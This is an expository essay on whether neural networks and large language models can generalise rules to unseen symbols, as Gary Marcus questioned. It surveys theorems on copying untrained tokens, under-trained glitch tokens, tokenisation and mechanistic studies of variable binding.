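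Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained only the last layer of ordinary two-layer transformers to tell αβα from αββ. These networks could handle new symbols, but they needed more examples and more passes through the data than fully trained ones. Starting with larger random attention weights helped. Fully trained transformers also needed a surprising amount of data for such simple tasks. Adding a trainable multiple of the plain comparison to each attention head's scores required one extra parameter per head and cut the data needed on several tasks about tenfold.

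#### Which symbols collide

The theorem uses squared error, but classifiers usually train on logistic or cross-entropy error. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, extended the result to logistic error. They split the trained network's score for a new string into an ideal score, which it would have if no training examples shared symbols, and a disturbance caused by the examples that do. The network labels the new string correctly if the ideal score is on the right side of zero by more than the disturbance.

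Guan and Bradic also showed that ρ is too crude a measure. In the task with αα and αβ, suppose there are 100 equally common symbols. Two αα examples share a symbol 1 per cent of the time, an αα and an αβ example 2 per cent of the time, and two αβ examples about 4 per cent of the time. The single value ρ = 50 does not capture these differences. Guan and Bradic also give two ways of choosing the symbols that have the same ρ and the same number of collisions but lead to different generalisation, because one concentrates the collisions on some examples and the other spreads them more evenly. So a large vocabulary makes collisions rarer on average, but does not guarantee that the remaining ones are harmless. Like the earlier theorem, this one applies to networks in which only the last layer is trained.

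### Copying a symbol that never appeared

In all these tasks, the answer is a familiar label. Marcus's main case was copying, where the answer is itself new, and for this Boix-Adserà and colleagues found a negative result. They studied a transformer with one attention layer that receives a single token and has to output the same token. The network uses one table of embeddings for both input and output, as many language models do. They prove in Theorem 4.1 that at the start of training, as the embeddings grow larger, the error on an unseen token stops falling, while the error on the training tokens falls.

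When the network trains on copying A, it learns roughly "to the extent that the input resembles A's list, output A's list". It learns the same for every other training token. Suppose there are 50 training tokens, each with a list of 10,000 random numbers. A new token D overlaps with each of them by only about 0.01, positive or negative. If a trained token's score for itself is 1, D's score for itself is about 50 × 0.01², or 0.005. The training token that overlaps most with D scores about 0.02. The network responds very weakly to D, and its highest-scoring output is a wrong token. Which token that is depends on the random embeddings. This is much like Marcus's result with "a blicket is a".

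Larger embeddings make the problem worse because random lists overlap less as they get longer. Copying also deteriorated in experiments as the embeddings grew. The theorem covers only the beginning of training, so it does not prove that copying would still fail at the end.

The fix adds one trainable parameter, *b*, to each attention head. The head adds *b* times the original list to its usual output. A larger *b* makes it easier to copy A, B or C, so training increases *b*, and the same *b* applies to the unseen token, D. According to Theorem 4.2, the error on D then falls from the start of training.

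This parameter is Marcus's copying network in another form. It multiplies every number in the list by the same weight, whichever token the list belongs to. In longer sequences, attention selects which token to copy, and the network has to learn that selection. Marcus could fairly say that the repair works because it builds in the operation he had said was missing.

The change also helped slightly with ordinary text. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters, from scratch on Wikipedia articles, with and without the two extra parameters per head (288 in total). They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The extra parameters reduced it from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection of articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. These reductions of about 6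 and 3 per cent reflect better prediction of mostly familiar words and do not show how well the model copied new ones.

### Names that become alike

The single parameter was not enough when a problem contained several unseen symbols. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, traced the failure to what happens to unused embeddings during training. An unseen token's embedding would keep its random initial values, apart from weight decay, if the embedding table were used only for input. When the same table also produces the output, the embedding changes at every step, because the softmax gives every token some probability of coming next and training lowers that probability for every token that did not. Unseen tokens are never the correct next token, so their embeddings all get nearly the same update, while weight decay shrinks the differences between them.

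Lemma 4.1 gives the rate for gradient descent. After one step, the distance between the lists of two unseen tokens is at most

(1 − λη + η*r*²*p*) × the previous distance

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, η is the learning rate, *r* is the greatest length of the vector that enters the output layer, and *p* is the highest probability the model gives to either token on any training example. Once the model has learned that these tokens never occur, *p* is close to 0 and the distance shrinks by a fraction λη at each step. If λη is 0.0001, less than 1 per cent of the original distance is left after 50,000 steps. The random lists that served as distinct names have by then become almost identical.

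Lazić and colleagues observed the same collapse with AdamW, the training procedure most language models use, although the lemma does not strictly apply to it. They then tested the collapse's consequences on logic problems such as "If A then B. Facts: A. Query: B?" Their ten-layer transformers had to write out each step of reasoning before answering, which requires copying symbols. They trained the transformers on between 150 and 9,600 different symbols and held back another 100.

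The standard transformer failed even when only the symbol in the query was new. In its reasoning it either left the new symbol out or wrote a familiar one in its place. Lazić and colleagues then added copy attention, a set of heads that pass the input embeddings straight to the output, as a more flexible version of the parameter *b*. This solved the problem for one new symbol if there were 9,600 symbols in training. With 600 or 2,400, the network copied the new symbol early in training but later lost the ability. When all the symbols in a problem were new, copy attention failed however many symbols there had been in training. Success then depended on how they treated the embeddings:

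| Embeddings | Standard transformer, all symbols new | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | fails | fails |
| Frozen at their random starting values | generalises | generalises better |
| Reset to random values every 100 steps | generalises with enough symbols in training | generalises |
| Reset only during the first 10,000 steps | fails after the resets stop | generalises, except with 150 symbols |

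The most direct remedy is therefore to leave the embeddings at their random initial values. But training normally makes an ordinary word's embedding reflect how the word is used, and freezing the embeddings prevents this. When Lazić and colleagues trained small models on web text, freezing the embeddings made their predictions considerably worse, while copy attention made them slightly better.

The collapse also occurs in released models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that Google left unused so that others could give them a meaning. Lazić and colleagues measured how closely token embeddings point in the same direction, where 1 means exactly the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the average was 0.78 for unused tokens and 0.09 for randomly selected used ones. In the largest, with 27 billion, the averages were 0.24 and 0.01. When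 they trained the smallest model further on logic problems, it reached 90 per cent accuracy in under 500 steps if the symbols were adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps if they were unused tokens.

### A transformer with variables by design

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, built a transformer that cannot depend on the names of its variables. The user declares which tokens are interchangeable, such as the letters in a logical formula. The network processes the input once for each of these letters, in parallel streams with the same weights. In each stream, one letter appears as "this one" and all the others as "another one". The formula "*a* and not *b*" becomes "this one and not another one" in the stream for *a*, and "another one and not this one" in the stream for *b*. The streams exchange information by averaging, and each letter's own stream supplies the details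 at the places where that letter occurs.

Renaming *a* and *b* as *c* and *d* produces the same two streams. Since averages do not depend on order, the network must give the same answer, with the new names in place of the old. Işık and Li prove this for every input and every setting of the weights, so it holds for any seed, with or without training.

They tested the new design on assigning true or false to the letters in a formula so that the whole formula is true. In one experiment they renamed the letters in the training data so that they always appeared in the same order, which left the logic unchanged but made it easy for the network to rely on the order. A standard transformer's accuracy fell from 96 to 42 per cent. The new design, trained on the same data, scored 98 per cent. After training on formulas with up to five letters, it scored 95 per cent on a test set with longer formulas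 and up to ten letters.

A model can give correct answers without this kind of consistency. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model since replaced by newer ones, solved 99.7 per cent of the original test formulas after four worked examples. But when Işık and Li renamed the letters in formulas with five different letters, it gave a different solution almost every time. These solutions could all be correct, because most such formulas have several. Some of the variation may also come from the random sampling that language models normally use.

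This network comes closest to what Marcus asked for, and it does not eliminate variables. The streams are placeholders, the letters are their values, and the shared weights are operations that apply to any value. But building variables in can also limit a network. Computing time and memory grow with the number of letters, which Işık and Li kept to ten, whereas a long computer program can have hundreds of variables. The network also cannot introduce a new variable, as someone writing a proof or a program often must, because a letter gets a stream only if it occurs in the input.

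## What is an unseen input for a large language model?

Marcus's argument concerns units that were never active in training. In a large language model, the nearest equivalent of an input unit is a token in the vocabulary, because each token has its own embedding vector in a table of weights. But inventing a word such as "blicket" does not create an untrained token, because a separate program called a tokeniser splits any word that lacks its own token into existing tokens before the model receives the text.

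### How "blicket" becomes familiar

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary starting from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds a rule that merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is as large as the designer wants (50,257 tokens for GPT-2). The tokeniser then applies these rules to any text, giving priority to the earliest.

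Suppose the rules include merges that build *bl*, *ck*, *et*, *ick* and finally *icket*, which is common because of *ticket* and *cricket*. The tokeniser then encodes "blicket" in stages:

b l i c k e t → bl i ck et → bl ick et → bl icket

Another vocabulary might divide the word differently, but single bytes stay in the vocabulary, so practically any string has an encoding.

The model has received *bl* and *icket* as inputs in many other words, so training has changed their weights. Each has also often been the correct next token, so training has not suppressed either output. This removes both causes of the failure on "a blicket is a". By Marcus's original definition, the word now lies inside the training space because it is a new combination of familiar feature values.

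Marcus's narrower definition, which gives each function its own training space, is harder to apply to a language model. He argued that S O C lies outside the training space of his letter-reversal puzzle under virtually any encoding. A language model receives the puzzle's examples in its prompt, and they do not change its weights. It was trained earlier, on text that may well include reversed strings containing S, O and C.

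Marcus also objects that a carefully chosen input code, together with the "usually hidden pre-processor" that delivers it, would explain a network's success. A tokeniser is such a pre-processor. It is an ordinary symbolic program, separate from the network, that applies its rules to any string. However, nobody chose its code to make copying work. The merge rules come from counting pairs, and the same vocabulary is used for translation, arithmetic and programming.

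Tokenisation explains why a new word doesn't bring in untrained units, but the copying has to be explained by something in the network. To complete "a blicket is a", the model has to output *bl* and then *icket*, and nothing in the tokeniser makes it do so. Tupper and Shahriari gave their networks letter codes with overlapping features, and the networks still scored YZ as highly as YY.

Producing words piece by piece also avoids Marcus's other objection to distributed encodings, that they blend answers such as "Arthur" and "Victoria" by switching on the pieces of both at once. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, a sampling program picks one, and the model uses that choice in its next prediction. After *Vict*, for example, it can make *oria* likely and *hur* unlikely.

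### Tokens that training left out

Designers usually build the tokeniser before they train the model, and often from different text. A string that is common in the tokeniser's sample gets its own token, even if it rarely or never appears in the model's training text. Such a token is the direct counterpart of Marcus's silent unit.

The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a Reddit user who posted in a forum devoted to counting. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) report in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that when they asked GPT-3 models to repeat this and other strange tokens, the models often evaded the request or answered with an unrelated word.

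Rumbelow and Watkins also gave three smaller models a few examples of repetition and then tested them on 85 of these tokens, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings. All three did noticeably worse on the strange tokens. The nonsense strings were presumably new to the models too, but they consisted of ordinary tokens, so the poor results came from the strange tokens themselves rather than from the novelty of the strings.

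Byte-pair encoding also produces untrained tokens because it keeps the intermediate pieces of every merge. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, contains "TheNitrome" as well as the username "TheNitromeFan". The shorter string occurs every time the longer one does, but the tokeniser always merges it further, so the model never receives it as a token. A single document can be enough to create such tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to one file that repeated a string of Latin words without spaces to show how long a variable name can be.

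### What happens to an unused vector

Some models use one table of token vectors for both input and output, while others use separate tables. If the tables are separate, only weight decay can change the input vector of a token that never occurs in the training text, and weight decay is applied differently in different models.

An unused output vector, by contrast, changes at every step, for the reason that Lazić and colleagues gave: training lowers the probability of every token that does not come next. Call the vector that enters the output layer *h*. A token's score is the dot product of *h* and the token's output vector, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gives a token probability *p* and a different token comes next, gradient descent changes the first token's output vector by

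−learning rate × *p* × *h*

If *h* is (1, 2), *p* is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the vector changes by (−0.05, −0.1), which lowers the token's score for the same *h* by 0.25. Unused tokens get nearly the same changes, so their vectors move in a common direction, away from the average *h*. Land and Bartolo suggest that this direction lets the model reliably give very low scores to tokens that are never correct.

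If one table serves both purposes, this drift also changes what the network receives when an unused token finally appears in its input. The possible outcomes are:

| Design | Example | Input vector of an unused token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tables, no weight decay on them | OLMo v1 | keeps its starting value |
| Separate tables, decay only on weights in use | GPT-NeoX | keeps its starting value |
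| Separate tables, decay on every vector | OLMo v1.7 | shrinks almost to zero |
| One shared table | GPT-2, Gemma | drifts in the same direction as other unused tokens |

Only the first two designs reproduce Marcus's case exactly. In the third, the starting value may still matter, because shrinking a vector does not change its direction. Many current transformers rescale vectors to a standard length as they enter each layer, so the first layer can receive a vector with the random starting direction at nearly full length.

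Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the strange tokens stay close to their starting values. They found that these tokens' vectors were unusually close to the average vector in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but unusually far from it in the largest GPT-2. Both sizes of GPT-2 have a shared table, whereas GPT-J has separate ones, so this feature cannot explain why the two sizes differ. Rumbelow and Watkins thought that different starting values might explain it, though they had no information about how the models' training had differed.

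### How many there are

These effects leave traces in a model's weights. Land and Bartolo used these traces to find under-trained tokens without access to the training text. For models with separate tables, they looked for unusually short input vectors. For models with a shared table, they averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused and looked for other vectors pointing in nearly the same direction.

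They then tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens in each model with prompts that repeat a string enough to make an ordinary token a very likely continuation. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability was below 1 per cent in every prompt.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
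| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The share is lowest for GPT-NeoX, whose designers trained the tokeniser and the model on the same collection of text. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokeniser but was trained on different text, and it has about three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed under-trained token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

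OLMo v1.7 has public training data, so Land and Bartolo could check their method against actual token counts. The traces in the weights closely matched how often each token occurred, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When they tested nearly the whole vocabulary instead of the top 2 per cent, the number of confirmed under-trained tokens rose only from 175 to 191. The 2 per cent cut-off may have missed more in Qwen1.5, where over four fifths of the tested tokens were under-trained.

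Newer models have such tokens too. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) found about 936 tokens with very short vectors in OpenAI's gpt-oss, 0.5 per cent of its vocabulary, and concluded that they had probably never occurred in training. Most are harmless. They are either reserved for special purposes or single bytes that ordinary text does not produce on their own.

### Which odd responses come from the starting values?

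A model fails to output an unused token because training pushed the token's score down at every step, whatever the starting values. Training kept the last output in the even/odd task at 0 in the same way. This explains why the token is missing from the reply, but not what the model produces instead.

The choice of wrong word is a better candidate. According to an archived Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), ChatGPT and one related model reliably answered "distribute" when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp". Another related model reliably answered "disperse", and models outside the GPT-3.5 family behaved quite differently. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes how such responses can identify which base model a company used to make an instruction-following model.

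One would expect this pattern if related models had inherited the same untrained vector. It resembles Marcus's simulation, in which the word that replaced *blicket* varied with the starting weights. But related models also share the rest of their pretraining, including any rare occurrences of the token in the text. To isolate the effect of the starting values, someone would have to train several models on the same text with different seeds and compare the wrong words they produce.

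Other responses fit this explanation less well. Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15 per cent of many thousands of GPT-3 replies contained "newcom", an ordinary token that the model could repeat without trouble. If each strange token had kept its own random vector, the errors would probably have differed between tokens. The shared error suggests that the vectors had something in common, such as the drift caused by the output layer, but outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not released GPT-3's vectors.

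The same token can also produce different errors in the same model. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, gives the example of " Nameeee", with a leading space, which DeepSeek's models sometimes treated as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. A token's vector stays the same from one request to the next, so the vector alone cannot explain this variation.

Some wrong answers have roughly the right meaning. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word for "people". A random vector would be unlikely to produce a near-translation, so the model must have learned something about the word's meaning without learning to copy it.

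Errors of this kind may be far more common than untrained tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive recent study, tested every token in ten open models by asking each model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9 and 19.5 per cent of tokens failed at least one test, and between 6.8 and 9.6 per cent failed the repetition test. In Llama 3.1 8B, 11,733 tokens failed at repetition, about 21 times as many as Land and Bartolo had confirmed as under-trained in its predecessor. Land and Bartolo used a different and much stricter test, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the failing tokens did occur in training.

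Tang and colleagues then tried to repair these failures without changing the tokeniser or the model. For each failing token, they searched for a sequence of other tokens that spelled the same string and worked better, and substituted it after tokenisation. On average, 85 per cent of the failing tokens passed all three tests after this replacement. The same network can therefore handle a string in one code but not in another, which gives some support to Marcus's view that the code partly explains a network's behaviour.

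The number of tokens repaired also depends on how their strings are split. In the three models where Tang and colleagues compared simpler methods, undoing only the last merge repaired 38 to 44 per cent of the tokens. Splitting the strings into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54 per cent, although most characters must be very familiar to the models.

### Testing with words that may not be new

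Marcus knew that his network had never received *blicket*, because he had written all its training sentences. The word has since appeared in his paper and in many studies of how children learn about causes, so it is probably in the training data of current language models. Outsiders often cannot check whether a model's training data included a particular word. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, for example, describes the data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

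The problem affects tests designed for networks trained from scratch. *COGS* (2020) is a benchmark in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. It tests words in grammatical roles that they never had in its training sentences, much as Elman tested *boy* as an object. A language model's pretraining data, however, may contain the same word in that role thousands of times. Such exposure could easily affect the results. When *COGS* increased the number of training examples for each such word from one to 100, all three of its networks generalised significantly better to the word's new roles.

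Kim, Linzen and Smolensky drew attention to this uncontrolled exposure in 2022. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended their experiment by replacing words in the benchmark with ones the models had not seen in pretraining. Scores dropped drastically for the pretrained models but not for models without pretraining.

Symmetry predicts the second result. For a network trained from scratch, the words are arbitrary labels whose weights all start from the same distribution, so renaming them should make no difference on average. A pretrained model, however, cannot apply what it had learned about the original words to the new ones. The drop therefore shows that part of its score depended on familiar words, but it does not show that the model had merely memorised the answers. Unfamiliar strings may also be harder for other reasons, for example because they are split awkwardly into tokens.

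*Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) provides evidence that pretraining helps for reasons beyond exposure to the test words. Models pretrained only on other languages, or only on computer code, still generalised significantly better on *COGS* and on SCAN, another English-based benchmark, than models trained from scratch. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made generalisation worse. Code contains many English words, but neither it nor the text in other languages is likely to contain many of the benchmarks' words in the relevant grammatical roles.

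One way to get a new word is to generate it at random. There are about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ strings of 12 lower-case letters. Even a training text of 100 trillion characters can contain at most 10¹⁴ of them, so a random string has at most about a 0.1 per cent chance of being in it. Although the word is almost certainly new, its pieces are familiar, and so is the task of copying an arbitrary string, because computer code and web pages are full of random identifiers that occur more than once.

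A reserved token that the developer never used is new in a stricter sense. But it may be a poor test of whether the model has learned a rule, because training has pushed its output score down and may have changed its input vector too. To know whether an ordinary word appeared in training, researchers need either a model with public training data, such as OLMo, or a model they pretrain themselves after removing the test words from the data.

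## Do large language models bind variables, and does that answer Marcus?

If a language model completes "a blicket is a" correctly, some part of the network must have copied the word's tokens, *bl* and *icket*. When a model's weights are public, researchers can look for that part by patching. They record what one component computes for one prompt, insert that result while the model processes a different prompt, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the component helps cause the answer.

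### Copying what came next

The simplest copying mechanism in language models is the induction head, one of the many attention heads that a transformer runs in parallel. Whatever token the text ends in, the head uses the same weights to attend to the token that followed it earlier and raise that token's probability. In "a blicket is a", *bl* followed the earlier "a", so the head raises the probability of *bl*. Once the text ends in *bl*, the head does the same for *icket*.

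Olsson and colleagues described these heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They identified the heads by repeating sequences of random tokens and measuring where each head attended. The heads appeared abruptly during training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models damaged this ability, which showed that the heads contributed to it. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational.

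However, literal copying solves only part of Marcus's task. Suppose the prompt also contains his training sentences, "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". Only *rose* and *tulip* then follow "is a", so copying the word after the longest match gives the wrong answer. To answer *blicket*, a model has to use the pattern that the last word repeats the second.

### A signal for "first item" or "second item"

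In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such a mechanism in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each prompt contained two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and a third missing its last token, all made from randomly chosen English tokens. Unlike the infants in the 1999 study, the model had to produce the missing token, and it was right 95 per cent of the time.

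Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads do the work:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third token of each example with the first two and record which one it matches.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use those records to predict whether the missing token will repeat the first or the second item.
3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" fetch the token in that position.

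Their patching test separates an item's role from its identity. Here is a shortened version with one complete example per prompt:

| Prompt | Pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| river lamp river, chair stone | ABA | chair |
| lamp river river, stone chair | ABB | chair |

The third token is *river* in both prompts, and the answer to both is *chair*. If the early heads passed on only the token's identity, patching their output from the second prompt into the first would not change the answer. Yang and colleagues found that the patch moved the first prompt's answer towards *stone*, which is wrong for both prompts, as expected if the heads pass on "same as the second item".

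They also removed heads, starting with those that had the largest effect in the patching test, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the heads that had the smallest effect in the same layers, the probability reached zero only after almost all the heads were gone. Each of these tests used just 20 prompts, though the pattern was clear.

The placeholders in this model are imperfect. The outputs of the first two groups of heads mostly reflected roles but also contained traces of the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

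### Tags that link a name to a fact

A model that reads "Alice is friendly and Bob is tall" has to keep track of which description belongs to which person. Feng and Steinhardt studied how models do this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2024). According to the summary of their findings in Li and Webb's *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), the model adds one identifying vector to its representations of *Alice* and *friendly*, and a different one to those of *Bob* and *tall*. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the attribute with the same identifier. To test whether the identifiers cause this behaviour, Feng and Steinhardt swapped them inside the model, which then attributed each fact to the wrong person.

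Marcus had described nearly the same scheme in 1998. His list of ways to build variable binding into a network included attaching a shared identification code to a variable and its current instance, and giving each variable its own bank of units, whose activations represent its current value. He presented both as things a designer might build, but Feng and Steinhardt found the first in models trained only to predict text.

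### Learning to follow assignments

Studies of already trained language models can't easily show how binding develops. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) therefore trained a transformer from scratch on 450,000 short programs. Sixteen lines in each program set a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, and a final line asked for the value of one letter. If the program contains k = 2, j = k and w = j, the value of w is 2. These chains of assignments had up to four steps, and each program also contained assignments irrelevant to the answer.

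At first the network answered correctly about 12 per cent of the time, having learned only that the answer is a digit. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent, mainly because it gave the digit from one of the first two lines, which was often correct because long chains tended to start there. Much later its accuracy rose again, ending above 99.9 per cent on programs held back from training.

To see how the trained network did this, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain, recorded the resulting activations, and patched them into the network's run on the original program one position at a time. In many programs, patching a position along the chain made the network output the new digit. The positions where this worked moved along the chain from layer to layer, so the network was passing the value from one assignment to the next. For some programs whose answer was on the first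 line, it still sent the digit straight to the end, as in its earlier shortcut. In the four-step programs, Wu and colleagues lost track of the signal partway along the chain.

All 26 letters had appeared in training, so the test programs lay inside the training space. But a letter stood for different digits in different programs, so the network could not store a letter's value in its weights and had to bind the letter anew in each program.

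Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, went further by removing the fixed meaning of every symbol except "=" and the comma. Their transformer read sequences of facts, such as "kc = f", about small mathematical groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, such as adding hours on a clock face. Todd and colleagues randomly reassigned the meanings of the 16 symbols for every sequence, and the network had to complete new facts. With enough facts in the sequence, it was almost always right, even for eight-element groups absent from training.

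Patching traced most of the copying to one attention head. When Todd and colleagues inserted its output into a sequence where no earlier fact could be copied, the probability of the target answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head raised it by more than 0.08. If the exact fact was missing but "ck = f" was present, the same head copied *f* from there, even in groups where the order matters and *f* is wrong. The head copies whatever it attends to, much like a copy instruction, and something else has to ensure that copying is appropriate.

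The network was much weaker when it had to chain facts together. For example, if *xg* = *f* and *gy* = *h*, then *fy* must equal *xh*. It scored about 60 per cent with 50 facts and 57 per cent with 100 on questions that required this kind of reasoning, compared with at least 92 per cent on questions that other strategies could solve. So a network can treat its symbols as variables and still fail to learn some of the rules that hold for them.

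### Roles and fillers

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested a more general idea about how networks represent structure. Adding the vectors for the words in a sentence loses their order. If *cats* is (2, 1) and *dogs* is (1, 3), the two nouns add up to (3, 4) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

A tensor product keeps the order by multiplying each number in a word's vector by each number in a vector for its role. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). The nouns of "cats chase dogs" then give a table whose columns are (2, 1) and (1, 3), while those of "dogs chase cats" give the same columns in the opposite order. The full formula is

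*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

where *f*ᵢ is the vector for the *i*-th word, or filler, *r*ᵢ is the vector for its role, ⊗ is the tensor product, and *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to vectors inside small networks and seven language models. When they replaced the vectors with the formula's output, the networks' behaviour usually changed little. They also moved *clever* from the subject to the object in the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network responded as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In OpenAI's gpt-oss, such edits had the intended effect 90.3 per cent of the time, averaged over tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language.

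The formula could also predict combinations that McCoy and colleagues left out when fitting it, such as *scientist* as a subject. This is evidence that the models represent words and roles separately. It does not show that they can use a word in a role absent from their training, because that training certainly included *scientist* as a subject. McCoy and colleagues stress this difference. They note that many networks fail on new combinations, and suggest that a network may build these orderly representations only for combinations it has encountered.

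### Varied data and the design of the network

None of these studies shows whether the transformer's design is responsible. Li and Webb addressed this by training networks from scratch to complete ABA and ABB patterns, varying the data and the design. They measured the average difference between a network's activations for the two patterns at the third token. They added this difference to the activations for new prompts and counted how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer, which they call the flip rate.

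| Tokens in vocabulary | Patterns in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

The networks with 100 tokens and two patterns completed new prompts correctly despite their low flip rate. They had apparently learned another solution that worked for familiar tokens. The flip rate rose sharply with much more training.

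Li and Webb also trained networks in which each token could fill only the A role or only the B role, and swapped the roles at test. The networks failed with a vocabulary of 100 tokens but passed with larger ones, so they could then use a familiar token in a role it had never filled in training.

Surprisingly, a fully connected network without attention had a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs with 10,000 tokens, and it also passed the test with swapped roles. It needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. Removing various features of the transformer also made little difference. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, rather than the architecture, is the main reason symbolic mechanisms emerge.

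This conclusion goes too far when applied to Marcus's argument, because their fully connected network was very different from his. It used the same table of token vectors for every position and for the output, and its residual connections copied each layer's input forward with a weight of 1.0. In the ABB pattern, the correct answer is the last token of the prompt, so these connections carry it directly to the output. Marcus would count such copying connections as built-in machinery.

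The ABA pattern is more impressive because the network had to learn weights that move an earlier token into that place, whichever token it is. But every token had occurred in training, so the experiment does not contradict the proofs about unseen symbols.

### New words, altered symbols and longer problems

Behavioural studies test whether networks can apply a new rule at all. Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) is the best-known attempt to train this ability directly. In meta-learning, a network practises on many small tasks, rather than one, so that it gets better at learning the next. The tasks here used made-up words whose meanings changed from task to task, so a small transformer had to infer them from the examples in its input.

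The transformer then interpreted new instructions about as systematically as people did, and made some of their characteristic mistakes. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that such networks explain people's varied answers better than a purely symbolic model, which would always apply the rule correctly. The result fits Hadley's view that adults solve a new puzzle by combining skills they already have, since the transformer had been trained extensively on tasks of the same kind.

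Tests with altered symbols gave less consistent results. In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 and earlier models letter puzzles such as "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?", using a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse than with the normal alphabet, while people still did well. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the puzzles required counting along an unfamiliar list, which those models did badly, and that GPT-4 could solve them when allowed to write and run code. A model might therefore have the right rule but be unable to carry it out reliably.

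The same question arose over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, on puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt contained the algorithm.

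Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that a full list of moves could exceed the models' output limits and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, the models did well. Such a program is a rule with variables, so writing one shows that a model can express the rule in general terms, though one could object that the internet contains many copies of this program. Apple's experiment tested whether a model can apply the rule hundreds of times without error. People who know the method also make mistakes in long calculations, so failing this test is weak evidence that a system lacks variables.

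Models have improved a lot since these studies. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments by acting in them, without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people could solve every environment when the test launched in March 2026, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

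These scores show that language models can do more than repeat patterns tied to familiar tasks. To play a new game well, a system must keep track of what each object does and apply what it has learned to new layouts. But the score doesn't show whether it does this with placeholders and values or with some other method that works well enough. The 30-point gap between the two setups also shows that the software around the model affects the result.

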